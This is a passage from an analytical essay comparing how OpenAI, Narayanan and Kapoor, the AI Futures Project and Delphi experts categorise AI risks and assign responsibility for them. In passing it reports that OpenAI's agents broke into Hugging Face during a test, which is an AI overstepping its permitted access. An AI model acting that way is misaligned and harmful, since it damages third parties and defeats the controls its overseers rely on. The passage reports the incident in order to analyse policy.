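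OpenAI's definitions of harm show the same mixture. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) uses the far lower thresholds from California's SB 53, but describes the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The law added categories and definitions to the company's own without replacing them.

Events can also change a company's priorities and then its categories. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical cyber threshold. If a model reaches that threshold, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days later, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging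 Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

By November OpenAI was also presenting its safeguards along a different axis, the stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Sorting by stage suits the earlier incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The order of events suggests that experience changed the company's priorities, and that it changed its categories afterwards to match.

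### Resilience instead of restriction

People can also use much the same categories and reach opposite policies because they disagree about what lies behind each danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They reinterpret the familiar dangers accordingly:

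- *Races and accidents.* Companies in many industries, from meatpacking to steamboats, have cut corners on safety because other people paid for the accidents. These races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach, adapted to each sector, to work for AI.
- *Misuse.* A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The main defences should therefore be outside the model, such as email filters and better security for the accounts that criminals attack.
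- *Misalignment.* They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They expect the defences against misuse to protect people from misaligned systems too.

Some researchers conclude that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting who can have powerful AI. Restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, and a leaked model or a cheaper training method could make them ineffective. Better security for hospitals and power grids would help no matter who attacked.

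Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an "internet risk". A government that classifies it as an AI risk may focus on restricting models, while one that classifies it as a biosecurity risk may screen orders for dangerous genetic material, which can also stop terrorists who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that regulation tends to "create or reify categories". If a law classifies all AI in insurance as "high-risk", software that only reads scanned forms could face the same rules as software that decides claims.

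*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a different explanation for why governments favour restrictions. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone against a few AI companies. If this is right, a better classification would not be enough to change policy, because the obstacle is the government's capacity to carry out resilience measures.

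The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster progress, accepts that outside defences are valuable while AI is close to human ability. It argues that they would fail against a far more capable system. Email filters stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment.

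The group also rejects "speculative risk" as a category. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, but forecasters also disagree widely about how likely it is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group compares the category to how people dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

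The criticism of the category is persuasive, since uncertainty about whether a danger exists is no reason to act as if it doesn't. But it overstates how far Narayanan and Kapoor ignore the danger, because they recommend research on AI risks, early warning systems and readiness to change course. Their argument is weaker where they expect a system to prove reliable in low-stakes settings before anyone gives it real power. OpenAI's agents caused harm from inside a test, before anyone had given them an important job. The argument also excludes military AI, where competition between states is most dangerous and no regulator can make every competitor pay for its accidents.

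*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but accepts that their policies may be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if attackers are gaining power quickly. A person's view of AI therefore doesn't determine which policies they support, and neither does their list of risks.

### The same actors for nearly every risk

The Delphi experts mostly held the same actors responsible across different risks, which suggests that a risk's category does not determine who has to act. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median rating of responsibility was 4 or 5 for both general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies on nearly all 24 risks. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks. One expert reasoned that developers choose the design and default settings that shape everything downstream.

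This can be reconciled with DeepMind's decision to leave structural risks to others, although the two seem to conflict. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of the obligation to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. A developer could be rated highly responsible for a race between companies because it helps to cause the race, even if it couldn't end the race alone. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the full burden while everyone shares the benefit.

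The ratings are also opinions about who should act. They don't show who does act or what anyone should do. A government that held the same developer responsible for a bioweapon, a rogue agent and a race to release unsafe models would still need a different rule for each.
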